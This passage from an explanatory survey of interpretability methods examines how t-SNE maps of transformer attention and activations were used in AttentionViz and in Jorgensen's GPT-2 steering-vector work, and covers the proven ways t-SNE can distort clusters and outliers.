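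$$\frac{e^{(q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot v)/\sqrt{64}}}{\sum_l e^{(q_i \cdot k_l + q_i \cdot v)/\sqrt{64}}} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot v/\sqrt{64}}\, e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64}}}{e^{q_i \cdot v/\sqrt{64}} \sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{64}}} = a_{ij}.$$

Adding a constant to the squared distances in t-SNE's affinities also leaves the affinities unchanged. Yeh and colleagues add the same vector $v$ to every key, chosen so that the average key equals the average query. They don't shift the queries, because adding a vector $u$ to every query would change the attention weights: the extra term $u \cdot k_j$ differs from key to key.

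The second change multiplies every query by a number $c$ other than zero and every key by $1/c$. The factors cancel in each dot product:

$$(c\,q_i) \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{c} k_j\right) = q_i \cdot k_j.$$

If queries have an average length of 1 and keys an average length of 9, then $c = 3$ gives both an average length of 3. For each head, Yeh and colleagues choose the $c$ that gives the strongest correlation between distance and dot product, with extra weight on pairs that are close together, rather than simply equalising the lengths. Scaling affects cosine distance only in combination with the shift, which moves the vectors relative to the origin.

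Neither change affects attention, but both affect the map. For example, a query (1, 2) has dot products of 34 and 32 with the keys (10, 12) and (12, 10). Without the division by $\sqrt{64}$, the keys receive 0.88 and 0.12 of the attention, although they are almost equally far from the query, at distances of 13.5 and 13.6. Adding (−10, −10) to both keys lowers the dot products to 4 and 2 and leaves the attention unchanged, but the distances become 1 and 2.2, so the favoured key is now clearly closer. Adding (−10, −9) instead also leaves the attention unchanged, but both keys are then 1.4 from the query. Attention alone therefore doesn't determine where queries and keys should appear relative to each other on a joint map.

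To test how well their choices work in practice, Yeh and colleagues computed the Spearman rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product for each head. A value of −1 would mean that ranking query-key pairs by distance exactly reverses their ranking by dot product. On sentences from the Wiki-Auto data set, the mean over all heads was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2. For two vision transformers on photographs, the means were −0.873 and −0.884. Euclidean distance generally gave weaker correlations.

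These figures support treating nearness as a sign of attention, though more cautiously for GPT-2. If they include the scaling step, they somewhat overstate the relationship, since Yeh and colleagues chose $c$ to strengthen it. They also describe the vectors before t-SNE reduces them to two dimensions, a step that adds its own errors.

The maps also combine sentences that the model processed separately. With 200 sentences and about 5,000 keys, only about 25 keys come from the same sentence as a given query, and in GPT-2 the query can't attend to the later ones. Most of the keys near a query on the map are therefore ones it couldn't have attended to. They show what sort of token the query would attend to if it were available, but the attention weights are needed to see which tokens it did attend to.

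### From a spiral to an attention pattern

Yeh and colleagues noticed several spirals in layer 3 among the 144 t-SNE maps for BERT. In the map for head 9, they coloured each point by its token's position divided by the length of the sentence. The positions increased from the outside of the spiral to the inside. This suggested that the head attends by position, so they examined the attention weights in individual sentences and found that tokens mostly attended to the next token.

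This last step is the most important, because the attention weights don't depend on t-SNE or on the shift and scaling. But it covers only the sentences someone looked at. A fuller test would average the weight on the next token over all sentences and compare it with the same average in other heads.

The spiral shape needs a different explanation from the attention pattern. If each query lies near the key of the next token, and neighbouring positions have similar vectors, the points form a chain in order of position. t-SNE preserves such chains but can bend them, so the curvature may not exist in the 64-dimensional space. Yeh and colleagues connect the spiral to the transformer's input position vectors, which lie on a helix-like curve if trigonometric functions define them. But BERT learns its position vectors during training, so this explanation works for BERT only if the learned vectors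 form a similar curve. In interviews, experts suggested changing or removing the position vectors and redrawing the maps, which would test the idea directly.

Heads whose maps contained many small clumps often had even tighter positional patterns than those with spirals. Yeh and colleagues saw this by colouring positions in a repeating cycle of five, which makes an offset of one token easy to spot. Heads whose queries and keys overlapped heavily tended to attend from a token to itself or to other instances of the same token.

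The shapes mostly stayed the same across data sets. The exception was in some later layers of BERT, where queries and keys formed layered bands only for texts from a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In layer 8, head 9, most attention went to the start, middle and end of the text. Yeh and colleagues suggest that such heads find the boundary between the two sentences. A map of ordinary sentences wouldn't have shown the bands, so a map may miss what a head does if the inputs don't trigger that behavior.

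On one map from a vision transformer, Yeh and colleagues found tight pairs, each made up of the query and key of the same image patch, which suggested that patches were attending only to themselves. The attention weights were consistent with this. They also compared the head's two learned matrices and found a correlation of 0.94, which explains why a patch's query and key were so similar. This second check used the model's weights, so it didn't depend on which images they had plotted.

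### From separated clusters to a gap in vector length

In GPT-2's early layers, some maps showed queries and keys in clearly separate clusters even after the shift had aligned their averages. Yeh and colleagues coloured the points by vector length and saw that in many heads one kind of vector was much longer than the other. Over all heads, the average query length minus the average key length was −4.59 in GPT-2 and 0.41 in BERT. These differences led them to add the scaling step to the tool.

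The experts they interviewed couldn't explain the gap. The derivations above suggest that it may not reflect what the heads do. Attention stays the same if queries shrink and keys grow by the same factor, so the attention calculation doesn't determine the ratio of their lengths. A vector shared by all the keys would also lengthen them without affecting attention. The gap could still matter for training. Yeh and colleagues cite later work that attributes serious instability to query and key lengths growing out of control, although a gap between the lengths doesn't imply such growth.

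The two averages are also hard to interpret. In some GPT-2 heads the queries were longer and in others the keys were, so positive and negative differences partly cancel. Individual BERT heads could therefore have larger gaps than the average of 0.41. A ratio of lengths for each head would be more informative than a difference, because whether 4.59 is a large difference depends on how long the vectors are.

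Separate clusters can also have other causes. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) tracked queries and keys through training and found that both drift along the same line, which makes their dot products large in absolute value and allows sharper attention. If they drift in opposite directions along it, they end up apart. This could help explain why queries and keys are often separate before the shift, but it doesn't explain the difference in length.

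Yeh and colleagues also report that many GPT-2 heads direct most of their attention to the first token, especially in later layers. Two experts noticed this themselves while using the tool, and all the experts found it surprising. The pattern was visible in the attention weights, so that part of the tool contributed more to the discovery than t-SNE did. Earlier work had described the first token as a default target for heads when nothing in the text is relevant to them. Researchers now call this an attention sink, and *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) found a strong sink in randomly selected heads, which often do nothing useful for the given text.

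### Hypotheses and doubts

Before building the tool, Yeh and colleagues interviewed four doctoral students and a professor who were interested in interpretability. One said that forming hypotheses was the first step in their research and that "visualization can help formulate hypotheses to test". Others hoped to find redundant heads or signs that a model was attending to the wrong thing. Two of the five returned to try the finished tool, along with two new experts. Several of these four most valued the view of all the heads at once.

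One expert liked the spirals but worried about the distortion that t-SNE and UMAP introduce, asking, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Yeh and colleagues took this as a reason to add support for testing hypotheses, perhaps through interventions on the model. The interviews can't show whether the plots can be trusted, because the experts first saw a demonstration and some of the team's findings, and nobody counted how many of the experts' ideas turned out to be right.

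Viégas and Wattenberg later worked on a method that does include interventions, described in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the model a list of items followed by a category, such as fruit, and selected three heads that attended to the matching items. For each category, they averaged the products of query and key coordinates separately over matching and non-matching items, then took the difference. For each of five categories, this difference had only one important direction, so together the five directions defined a five-dimensional space.

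A PCA plot of that space showed clusters by category, with the queries arranged in the same pattern as the keys. Queries and keys were still separated along the first component, as in many of the earlier maps. If the offset is the same for every key, it has no effect on attention, as the shift derivation shows.

Lee and colleagues then swapped the five-dimensional parts of two keys, one from the requested category and one from another. Much of the attention moved from one item to the other, far more than when they swapped parts in five random dimensions. Some attention stayed, which suggests that these heads also use other features. The swap shows that the category information affects attention, which the closeness of two points on a t-SNE map can't show. But the researcher has to name the feature beforehand, while a map can suggest features nobody has thought of.

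### How much each study depended on its maps

The conclusions of Voita and colleagues' study rest on mutual information, neighbour counts and correlation analysis, so they would stand without the t-SNE panels. The panels make those results easier to grasp, and they show the masked cluster breaking up, a process that the averages only summarise. This use carries little risk as long as readers treat the numbers as the evidence.

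Yeh and colleagues had no reason to compute the lengths of GPT-2's queries and keys until they saw the separate clusters on their maps, although the computation doesn't require t-SNE. Once they had the lengths, their claim no longer depended on the map. The spirals led to a less novel result, since other researchers had already found heads that attend by position. But the spirals helped to pick out such heads among the model's 144 without reading the attention weights of each one. A head whose attention pattern leaves no visible shape on the map would be easy to miss this way.

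*AttentionViz* inspired the use of t-SNE in Jorgensen's study of GPT-2, and Voita and colleagues' word clusters led Jorgensen to ask what forms clusters in later layers.

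## A worked study: from plots of GPT-2 activations to steering vectors

Jorgensen wrote *Understanding and Controlling the Activations of Language Models* for a master's degree at Imperial College London. The dissertation starts with t-SNE maps and ends with vectors that change what GPT-2 writes, so we can see what each map led to. The maps cover models from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL. The dissertation doesn't report the perplexity or random seed, so readers can't reproduce the maps exactly.

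### Repeated strings

Voita and colleagues had found that information about a model's output increases from layer to layer. Jorgensen therefore began with a task whose output is known in advance. Each prompt is an instruction to repeat three letters, followed by the first two, as in "Repeat the string 'c k f'. c k". The first two letters can be any in the alphabet, and the third is one of a few, including a, f, q, u and w. All four sizes of GPT-2 correctly continued the prompts whose third letter was "f".

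At layer 8 of GPT-2 large, the t-SNE plot showed 26 clusters, one for each letter that could end the prompt. At layers 20 and 24, the points were instead grouped by the letter the model was about to output. Each output letter had its own region containing 26 small clusters.

The early clusters follow from the inputs, since only 26 different activations exist at the final token before the first layer, one for each letter. The regrouping is more informative, because attention must have brought the third letter to the end of the prompt. But the third letter is also the correct output in every prompt. A model that copied this letter forward without using it would produce the same map.

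Shorter prompts could show whether the activations follow the third letter of the string or the model's output. After "Repeat the string 'c k f'. c", the model should write "k", although the third letter is still "f". If the activations group by "k", they follow the output.

### Arithmetic and languages

The next maps used the addition, multiplication and shuffled addition strings described earlier. Addition and multiplication formed clear clusters in GPT-2 small. There was no reason to expect clusters by answer, because GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL are poor at arithmetic. Some shuffled strings lay among the addition strings at layers 1 and 4 but had moved away by layer 7. Jorgensen suggests that the early layers might not distinguish "2 + 2 =" from "+ 2 2 =", and that the shuffled strings later cluster by the order of "+" and "=".

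The final token might explain both observations, because only some of the shuffled strings end in "=" like the addition strings. We could check this by colouring the shuffled strings by their final token, then redrawing the map with only those that end in "=". If the order of the symbols matters, the remaining shuffled strings should still move away from the addition strings by layer 7.

Jorgensen also measured how varied each set's activations were, using singular values, which give the variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If they fall off quickly, a few directions describe the set well. They fell fastest for addition and multiplication, and more slowly for strings of the same form with random tokens in place of the integers. Jorgensen takes this as a sign that the model reuses similar activations for integer addition, but the vectors for 25 small integers may simply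 be more alike than those for random tokens. The singular values for addition and multiplication were almost identical, so only the map showed a difference between the two.

Since the arithmetic strings are so regular, Jorgensen turned to ordinary sentences in English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. In GPT-2 small, the languages were clearly separate with a little overlap, but French, Spanish and Portuguese mixed after the last block. Jorgensen suggests this is because the three languages share many tokens. However, they share the same tokens at layer 2, where they were separate on the map, so this explanation is incomplete.

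Many of the language clusters looked like lines rather than blobs, and Jorgensen couldn't say why. Sentence length is a plausible cause. GPT-2's position vectors lie along a curve, so if the points stand for final tokens, sentences of different lengths could spread out along a line. Colouring the points by token count would test this. GPT-2's tokeniser may also need more tokens for a sentence in one language than in another, so length could account for some of the separation between languages, and the same colouring would show how much.

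### Family stories

Jorgensen next asked which features affect a model's answer and at which layers they matter. The inputs were short stories about a family, followed by the unfinished sentence "The name of {matriarch}'s {relation} is". Each story introduces a father who paints, a mother who sculpts (the matriarch), their two children and the mother's brother. Every name is one of ten possibilities. GPT-2 XL can do simple reading comprehension of this kind, and Jorgensen mapped its activations at the final "is" for three sets of stories:

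- In the "fixed relation" set, the question is always about the brother, and his name varies.
- In the "fixed name" set, the answer is always Taylor, but the question is never about the brother.
- In the "fixed name and relation" set, the question is always about the brother, and he is always called Taylor.

After the first block, the points had already formed clusters. Jorgensen read the stories in each cluster and found that they shared the matriarch's name rather than the answer or relation. The proposed explanation is that her name appears three times in the template and each of the other names once, so if the first layer gathers information fairly evenly from all the tokens, her name should make the largest difference.

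Nearness could have the same effect, since the last mention of the matriarch ends three tokens before the final "is". If the first attention layer gives more weight to recent tokens, her name would dominate even if it appeared only once. But nearness can't be the whole explanation either, because the relation is even closer to the end, and in the "fixed name" set, where the relation varies, clusters by relation appeared only in deeper layers. Ending the prompt with "The name of the sculptor's brother is" could separate frequency from nearness, because the matriarch's name would still be the most frequent but would no longer be near the end.

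In deeper layers, the "fixed name" stories separated from the others first, and the remaining two sets later split apart as well. After the last block, each set also contained smaller clusters:

| Set | What the stories in a small cluster share |
|---|---|
| Fixed relation | The answer |
| Fixed name | The relation in the question |
| Fixed name and relation | The name of a cousin |

We would expect clusters by answer, because the model computes its next-token scores from these activations. The clusters by relation surprised Jorgensen more, because the model needs the relation to find the answer but not to output it. Jorgensen concludes that the model doesn't remove information it no longer needs.

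This conclusion is reasonable, since information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. But the map can't show how much of the information is left. The stories share the same answer and final token, so the relation may be the largest remaining difference between them, and t-SNE forms clusters from small differences as easily as from large ones.

The cousin's name was the strangest result, because the question was not about a cousin. Jorgensen tried the prompts on several GPT-3 models in OpenAI's online playground. The weakest sometimes answered with the cousin's name, and the larger ones gave it the second-highest probability. Jorgensen suggests that the map had revealed a way these models can fail.

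The evidence for this is thin. Jorgensen doesn't report how many prompts were tried, and if a story contains five wrong names, the cousin's would come second by chance in a fifth of cases. The test also used GPT-3, while the plot shows activations from GPT-2 XL, whose probabilities would have been easy to compute. The template printed in the dissertation has no cousin in it, so the plotted stories probably came from another version, and a reader can't check whether the cousin's name was close to the question, as the matriarch's was.

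### PCA reconstruction accuracy

Jorgensen compared the same sets with a second measure that doesn't use a map. It starts with the activations of a target set and finds the $k$ directions that describe them best. It then projects an activation $x$ from another set onto these directions and computes how much is lost. If the columns of $V$ are the $k$ directions, the relative error is

$$\frac{\|x - VV^{\top}x\|}{\|x\|}.$$

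For example, if an activation has a length of 5 and its projection has a length of 4, the lost part has a length of 3 and the error is 0.6. The dissertation calls this error the reconstruction accuracy but treats high values as a sign of similarity, so the plotted values are presumably 1 minus the error, or 0.4 in this example.

Jorgensen points out that the large mean shared by GPT-2's activations (the anisotropy discussed earlier) raises all the scores. The description of the method doesn't mention subtracting this mean, so the first direction probably lies close to it. In a simple model where each activation is a common vector plus an individual part, one direction gives even unrelated texts an accuracy of about 0.37 when the average cosine is 0.6, and 0.9 when it is 0.99. Changes from layer to layer may therefore reflect the common vector, so comparisons between sets at the same layer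 are safer.

With the "fixed name and relation" stories as the target, the "fixed relation" set scored higher in the early layers and the "fixed name" set in the later ones. So stories were more alike at first if they shared a question, and later if they shared an answer. The attention and MLP outputs showed a similar trend.

This agrees with the order of separation on the maps, where the stories with a question about a different relation separated from the group first. The agreement makes it unlikely that t-SNE created the pattern, but it can't rule out a problem with the inputs, since both methods used the same stories. Because the measure compares whole sets, it doesn't show which stories are near one another and couldn't have revealed the clusters by matriarch or cousin.

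### Genres and questions

For the genre maps, Jorgensen had GPT-3.5 write 200 fantasy stories, 200 science fiction stories and 200 sports stories. GPT-2 small's final-token activations clustered by genre in the later panels (layers 5 and 12). Jorgensen concludes that GPT-2 small represents genre from some intermediate layer onwards, but notes that the stories may share other properties because GPT-3.5 wrote them all.

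The panel for layer 0 is a useful control, because the final token's activation can't contain the genre before attention has acted. Any separation by colour there must come from how the stories end or how long they are. If the colours are mixed at layer 0 and separate at layer 5, attention must have brought in something from the rest of the story. That information could just be vocabulary, since stories about castles and spells use different words from stories about goals and whistles, whether or not the model recognises a genre. Stories that avoid the usual words for their genre would be a harder test.

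Jorgensen then added one of three questions to each story, asking what its genre was, how likely it was to happen, or how it continued. After the first block of GPT-2 XL, the points separated by both genre and question. Jorgensen takes this to mean that the model already represents both.

The effect of the question could have simpler explanations. All three prompts end in "A:", so they share a final token, but its position varies. By a rough count, the request to continue the story has 8 tokens and the question about genre has 16, so the final token comes about eight positions later in the genre prompt. The stories also differ in length, which should blur this effect. The words just before "A:" are probably more important. The genre and likelihood questions both end with an instruction to answer in one word, and the request to continue doesn't. Attention could pick up this difference in a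 single step, without the model interpreting the question.

Jorgensen used reconstruction accuracy to compare the effects of genre and question. The target was fantasy stories followed by the request to continue. Science fiction and sports stories with the same request scored higher than fantasy stories with the genre question, so the question had a larger effect than the genre. This may only be because the higher-scoring texts ended with the same words as the target.

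Another comparison is harder to explain that way. In the earlier layers, fantasy stories with the genre question were closer to the target than fantasy stories with no question. From about layer 35 of 48, the order reversed. Jorgensen suggests that the model treats a story with no question much like one followed by a request to continue it. These two sets end in different words, so their similarity in the late layers can't come from shared wording.

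The last experiment varied the wording of the genre question and measured similarity only by reconstruction accuracy, with a single direction. In GPT-2 small, the rewording "The genre of this story is:" was less similar to the original question than the two questions about other things were, perhaps because it doesn't end in "A:". In the final layer of GPT-2 XL, all the rewordings were closer to the original than those two questions. Jorgensen treats this as limited evidence that larger models are better at recognising when two prompts set the same task. The final activations may also have been similar because GPT-2 XL was about to give similar answers.

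### From a set of stories to a vector

The plots couldn't show how the model represents genre, so Jorgensen assumed that features are directions in activation space and tried to find a direction for each genre. If the assumption is right, adding the fantasy direction to the activations of an unrelated text should make the continuation more like fantasy.

*Activation Addition* (2023) had introduced a method of this kind. It subtracts the model's activations on one prompt, such as "Hate", from those on an opposite prompt, such as "Love", and adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes. With a steering vector for love, the model continued "I hate you because" with a compliment. However, fantasy has no obvious opposite, and a single prompt may not capture a genre, so Jorgensen averaged the activations from a set of stories.

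This didn't work well at first. To see what a vector stood for, Jorgensen computed its dot product with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and listed the highest-scoring tokens. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, the common vector made the lists for the three genres nearly identical and largely unrelated to any of the genres.

### Mean-centring

Suppose every activation from a fantasy story is the sum of a fantasy vector $f$, the common vector $b$ and an individual part $e_i$ that averages out to zero. The mean over $n$ activations is then

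$$\bar{x} = f + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \;\approx\; f + b.$$

For a broad sample of ordinary text with no feature in common, the mean is approximately $b$. Subtracting it leaves the fantasy vector:

$$\bar{x} - \bar{x}' \approx (f + b) - b = f.$$

Jorgensen calls this subtraction mean-centring. If $b$ has length 10, the three genre vectors have length 2, and all four are perpendicular to one another, any two uncentred means have a cosine similarity of 0.96. After centring, their similarity is 0.

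The algebra also explains the identical lists. A token with vector $t$ gets a score of $f \cdot t + b \cdot t$, and the second term is the same for all three genres. If $b$ is long, this term largely decides the ranking. The table shows the top five tokens at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, as reported in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023), the paper that followed the dissertation. Some tokens are fragments of words.

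| Genre | Before mean-centring | After mean-centring |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce |
| Science fiction | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar |
| Sports | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant |

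The sports list seems more about sports stories than sport itself. To isolate the sport, Jorgensen subtracted the mean of all three genres instead of the mean of ordinary text. The top tokens then included "applause", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

But the subtraction does more than remove what all stories share. If the genre vectors are $v_{\text{sports}}$, $v_{\text{fantasy}}$ and $v_{\text{sci-fi}}$, the result is

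$$\tfrac{2}{3}v_{\text{sports}} - \tfrac{1}{3}v_{\text{fantasy}} - \tfrac{1}{3}v_{\text{sci-fi}}.$$

The vector therefore also points away from the other two genres. The lowest-scoring tokens, which include "habitable", "sentient" and "interstellar", are consistent with this. Adding such a vector would make a text less like science fiction as well as more like sport.

Jorgensen gives a few examples of steering. In one, GPT-2 small continued a passage about a boy kicking a football. A vector made from fantasy stories minus sports stories turned the continuation into a tale about a strange creature at a lake. These examples show that such vectors can work, but Jorgensen did not systematically compare them with *Activation Addition*.

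A classification test gives firmer evidence. Jorgensen scored new texts by the dot product of their activations with the mean-centred fantasy vector. The area under the ROC curve was close to 0.95 at the output of attention layer 10 in GPT-2 small, so a random fantasy story scored higher than a random text from the other sets about 95% of the time. The test stories were not used to make the vector, but GPT-3.5 wrote both sets. The figure is also slightly too high because it comes from the layer and position in the network that scored best out of many.

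### Results of the follow-up paper

Jorgensen and colleagues then compared steering with and without mean-centring in three settings. In the first, they had GPT-2 small continue toxic comments while steering it with a vector made from affectionate text. Separate classifiers scored the continuations for toxicity and positive sentiment. The mean-centred vector produced less toxic and more positive continuations than either the uncentred vector or the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. A vector made from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive, so the choice of texts gives some control over the result.

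In the second setting, the model was given the first half of a story in one genre and continued it while a vector steered it towards another. The continuations used more words typical of the new genre and fewer typical of the old one. Word counts are a weak measure here because a continuation could score well without telling a story.

The third test used function vectors, which are meant to make a model carry out a task. For example, adding the vector for naming capitals should make the model continue "England:" with "London". The simplest way to make one is to average the activations from prompts that demonstrate the task. Jorgensen and colleagues did this for six tasks in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. At layer 15, mean-centring raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French, while the other four tasks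 improved only slightly.

Mean-centring didn't help at every layer of GPT-J. If it works by removing the common vector, it should help most where that vector is longest, but Jorgensen and colleagues found no sign that changes in anisotropy between layers predicted the gains. The Llama-2 models had a much weaker common vector than GPT-J, so the benefit may also be smaller in other model families. The experiments are good evidence that subtracting the mean can help, but weaker evidence for the algebraic explanation of why it does.

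### What later work made of the idea

Mean-centring has since become one of several ways to make a steering vector. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) calls it an important improvement for methods that add a vector, and estimates the common vector from the same kind of 200-text sample. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* also covers methods that adjust the covariance of the activations as well as their mean.

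A more common approach takes the difference between the means of two contrasting sets of prompts, one with the feature and one without. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this as a widely used estimator. Mean-centring is the special case where the second set is ordinary text. With any two sets, the common vector cancels, just as it does in "Love" minus "Hate":

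$$(f_{\text{love}} + b) - (f_{\text{hate}} + b) = f_{\text{love}} - f_{\text{hate}}.$$

This suggests that earlier methods based on paired prompts were already removing the common vector, though this was not their stated aim. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) supports using the differences between paired activations by considering an idealised case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean difference then recovers that vector exactly, but PCA on the differences fails because they don't vary.

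*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) handles several classes at once by subtracting the mean of the class means from every activation. Jorgensen did the same to isolate the sports vector. The same caution applies to both, because a centred class mean depends on which other classes are in the comparison.

### What the plots contributed

Jorgensen gave the clear clusters by genre as the reason for using those stories to test ways of making vectors. That was sensible, because inputs that the model plainly distinguishes are a good place to start. But steering doesn't require clusters, since a direction can exist without producing any on a t-SNE plot. The follow-up paper's main text has no t-SNE plots, and its method also worked for affectionate text and for tasks such as naming capitals.

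Mean-centring is based on the finding that GPT-2's activations are off-centre, which Cai and colleagues reported and Jorgensen later confirmed by computing average cosine similarities. The idea of subtracting the mean came from Mu and Viswanath's earlier work on word vectors. A t-SNE plot based on Euclidean distance couldn't have revealed this offset, because it looks the same whether or not the activations share a common vector.

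Centring activations can greatly change how their similarity matrix looks. *Does GPT-2 Represent Controversy?* describes a small experiment with prompts of the form "[Thing] is". The shared wording made all the activations look alike, and groups appeared in the matrix only after the mean activation was subtracted.

Jorgensen's post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (2023), published under the name ojorgensen, presents mean-centring a month before the dissertation, again without a t-SNE plot. It also offers a guess about why the common vector exists. LayerNorm removes a vector's length, so without a common vector, the next layer would receive the same input for 0.5 and 5 units of a feature. If we add a common vector of length 10 at right angles to the feature, the two sums point about 3 and 27 degrees away from the common vector, so the next layer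 receives different inputs. Testing this guess would require changing the common vector and measuring the effect on the model's output, but not looking at clusters.

The maps were more useful for finding things that Jorgensen hadn't thought to measure. Looking at individual points and reading the stories behind them revealed the clusters by matriarch and by cousin, which the singular values and reconstruction accuracies would not have shown. Jorgensen didn't use the clusters in the steering work and, apart from the informal check on GPT-3, didn't test them further.

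## Distortions that t-SNE itself produces

Jorgensen's maps of family stories showed clusters that nobody had predicted, including some that followed a cousin's name. Before attributing such clusters to the model, we need to know what distortions t-SNE can introduce by itself. Even with sound inputs and settings, a map can show wide gaps where the activations have almost none, mix distinct groups, or put an outlier next to a cluster that is far from it in activation space.

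The proofs of recovery described earlier establish that well-separated clusters in the input will appear on the map. Bergam and colleagues proved that the reverse inference, from clusters on the map to clusters in the input, fails in several ways.

### Strong and weak clusters with the same map

Bergam and colleagues mainly measure how clustered a data set is with the silhouette score. For a point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b(i)$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

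$$S(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}},$$

and the score of the data set is the average over all points. A score of 1 means perfectly tight clusters, 0 means no separation, and a negative score means that the clusters overlap. If every point is 1 unit from its own cluster and 3 units from the other, the score is 2/3, or 0.67.

Their first theorem shows that for any data set with a positive silhouette score, and any $\varepsilon$ above 0 and up to 1, there is a second data set whose score is $\varepsilon$ times as high but whose possible t-SNE maps are exactly the same at every perplexity. A map with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score as close to 0 as we like.

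The proof relies on the fact that adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change the t-SNE map. In the example, the squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters. Adding 100 makes them 101 and 109, so the distances go from 1 and 3 to 10.05 and 10.44. The map stays the same even though the silhouette score drops from 0.67 to 0.04.

Bergam and colleagues made an "impostor" of a real dataset, a standard set of 2,638 blood cells that others had already reduced to 50 dimensions. They shrank the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and computed a new set of points with the resulting distances, which needs up to 2,637 dimensions. On the t-SNE map, the impostor's clusters looked as distinct as those of the real cells, although a table of the distances showed far weaker separation.

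Adding a constant doesn't change how the distances rank, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours, in the same order, in the impostor as in the original. The map of the impostor therefore shows neighbours as accurately as the map of the real cells does. It misrepresents only how separate the groups are.

Clusters can also be real when the silhouette score is low. Suppose two groups of activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 along each of 768 axes, and their centres are 10 units apart. Distances average about 39.2 within a group and 40.4 between groups, so the silhouette score is only 0.03. But someone who knows the direction between the centres can sort the activations almost without error. If t-SNE draws two clusters here, the groups are real, but a reader would be wrong to infer from the gap that the model represents texts from different groups as far less alike than texts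 from the same group.

Reducing the data with PCA first doesn't remove the problem. The constant then no longer cancels exactly, but Bergam and colleagues could still start with 1,000 points in two Gaussian clusters and make data sets with similar t-SNE maps and very different silhouette scores.

### Small changes with large effects

A second theorem shows that any two maps t-SNE can produce from a given number of points, however different, can come from two data sets whose squared distances are nearly identical, pair by pair. Bergam and colleagues illustrated this with 200 points that are all equally far from one another. They created versions of this data set in which the squared distances differed by at most 1% between any two versions, or about half a percent in distance. The resulting maps had very different shapes.

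They designed these alterations to produce particular maps, so the example doesn't show that a random disturbance of 1% would do the same. It also starts from points with no structure. The distances between them are all equal, so the alterations are the only information available to t-SNE, which is meant to pick up small differences of this kind. If the distances in a data set already vary by 30%, changing them by 1% should usually have little effect on which points are near each other.

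Adding a single point to a dataset can make its clusters disappear from a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. After they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters were no longer visible in the t-SNE map, though the PCA plot hardly changed.

In high dimensions, two random points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the centre, so a point added at the centre becomes the nearest neighbour of most others. If we treat the other 399 points as equally far away, the added point receives about 55% of each point's affinity at a perplexity of 30. As with near-duplicates, the wider Gaussians then blur the small differences that had separated the two clusters. This affects the whole map, whereas a duplicate affects only its own neighbours. The same happened with 5,000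 points. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could still change the shape of its clusters.

An interpretability researcher could cause this distortion by accident, because it comes from including the mean, and the mean activation of all the texts is a tempting reference point. Averaging activations over tokens carries a milder risk when texts differ greatly in length, because the averages of long texts vary less and so tend to lie closer to the centre. If a mean has to appear on the map, the researcher can add it after t-SNE has placed the other points.

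Bergam and colleagues also used RoBERTa, a transformer, to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 artificial points between the clusters, about one for every ten articles, could halve the articles' silhouette score on the map. Because the test used this many points, all of them averages built to connect different topics, it is weaker evidence of a danger in ordinary use.

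### Outliers drawn into clusters

Bergam and colleagues measure how far out a single point lies by dividing the widest empty gap that separates it from all the others by the diameter of the rest of the data, or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1. They prove that this ratio can't exceed about 3.3 on a large t-SNE map, however extreme the outlier is in the input, though their discussion of the theorem gives 3.6. In practice, the ratio was seldom above 0.2, and some outliers landed inside the cloud of other points.

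t-SNE pulls outliers towards their nearest neighbours on the map. Even an extremely remote point keeps a minimum total affinity in the input, but it would have almost none on the map if it were placed just as far away. Moving the point closer reduces this mismatch.

Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial transactions, including 50 fraudulent ones that lay far from the rest. PCA kept most of the fraudulent transactions separate, while t-SNE mixed them with the others. On the BBC articles, the topic clusters stayed intact even with 1,100 distant outliers, so clear clusters in a t-SNE plot don't show that the data are free of outliers.

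t-SNE can keep first-token activations together in an isolated cluster because they are near neighbours of one another. But a single text with an unusual activation has no such neighbours, so it is likely to end up at the edge of an ordinary cluster, where a researcher would probably take it for a typical member.

### Missed clusters and invented gaps

When an expected cluster is missing, a researcher can check the precision and recall scores of van der Hoorn and colleagues, who warn against relying on precision alone. If an activation has only a few neighbours, they can easily all share its label, so precision tends to be higher at low perplexity. Recall shows whether the group is also connected well enough to stay in one piece.

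t-SNE can also break up gradual variation. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, mapped the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. They point out that t-SNE and UMAP may place a child whose parents come from different continents inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. On their PCA plot, people from Central and South America with mixed ancestry appeared between the groups their ancestors came from. In another data set, of 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue, t-SNE emphasised separate clusters and didn't show the continuous course of development, which other methods did show.

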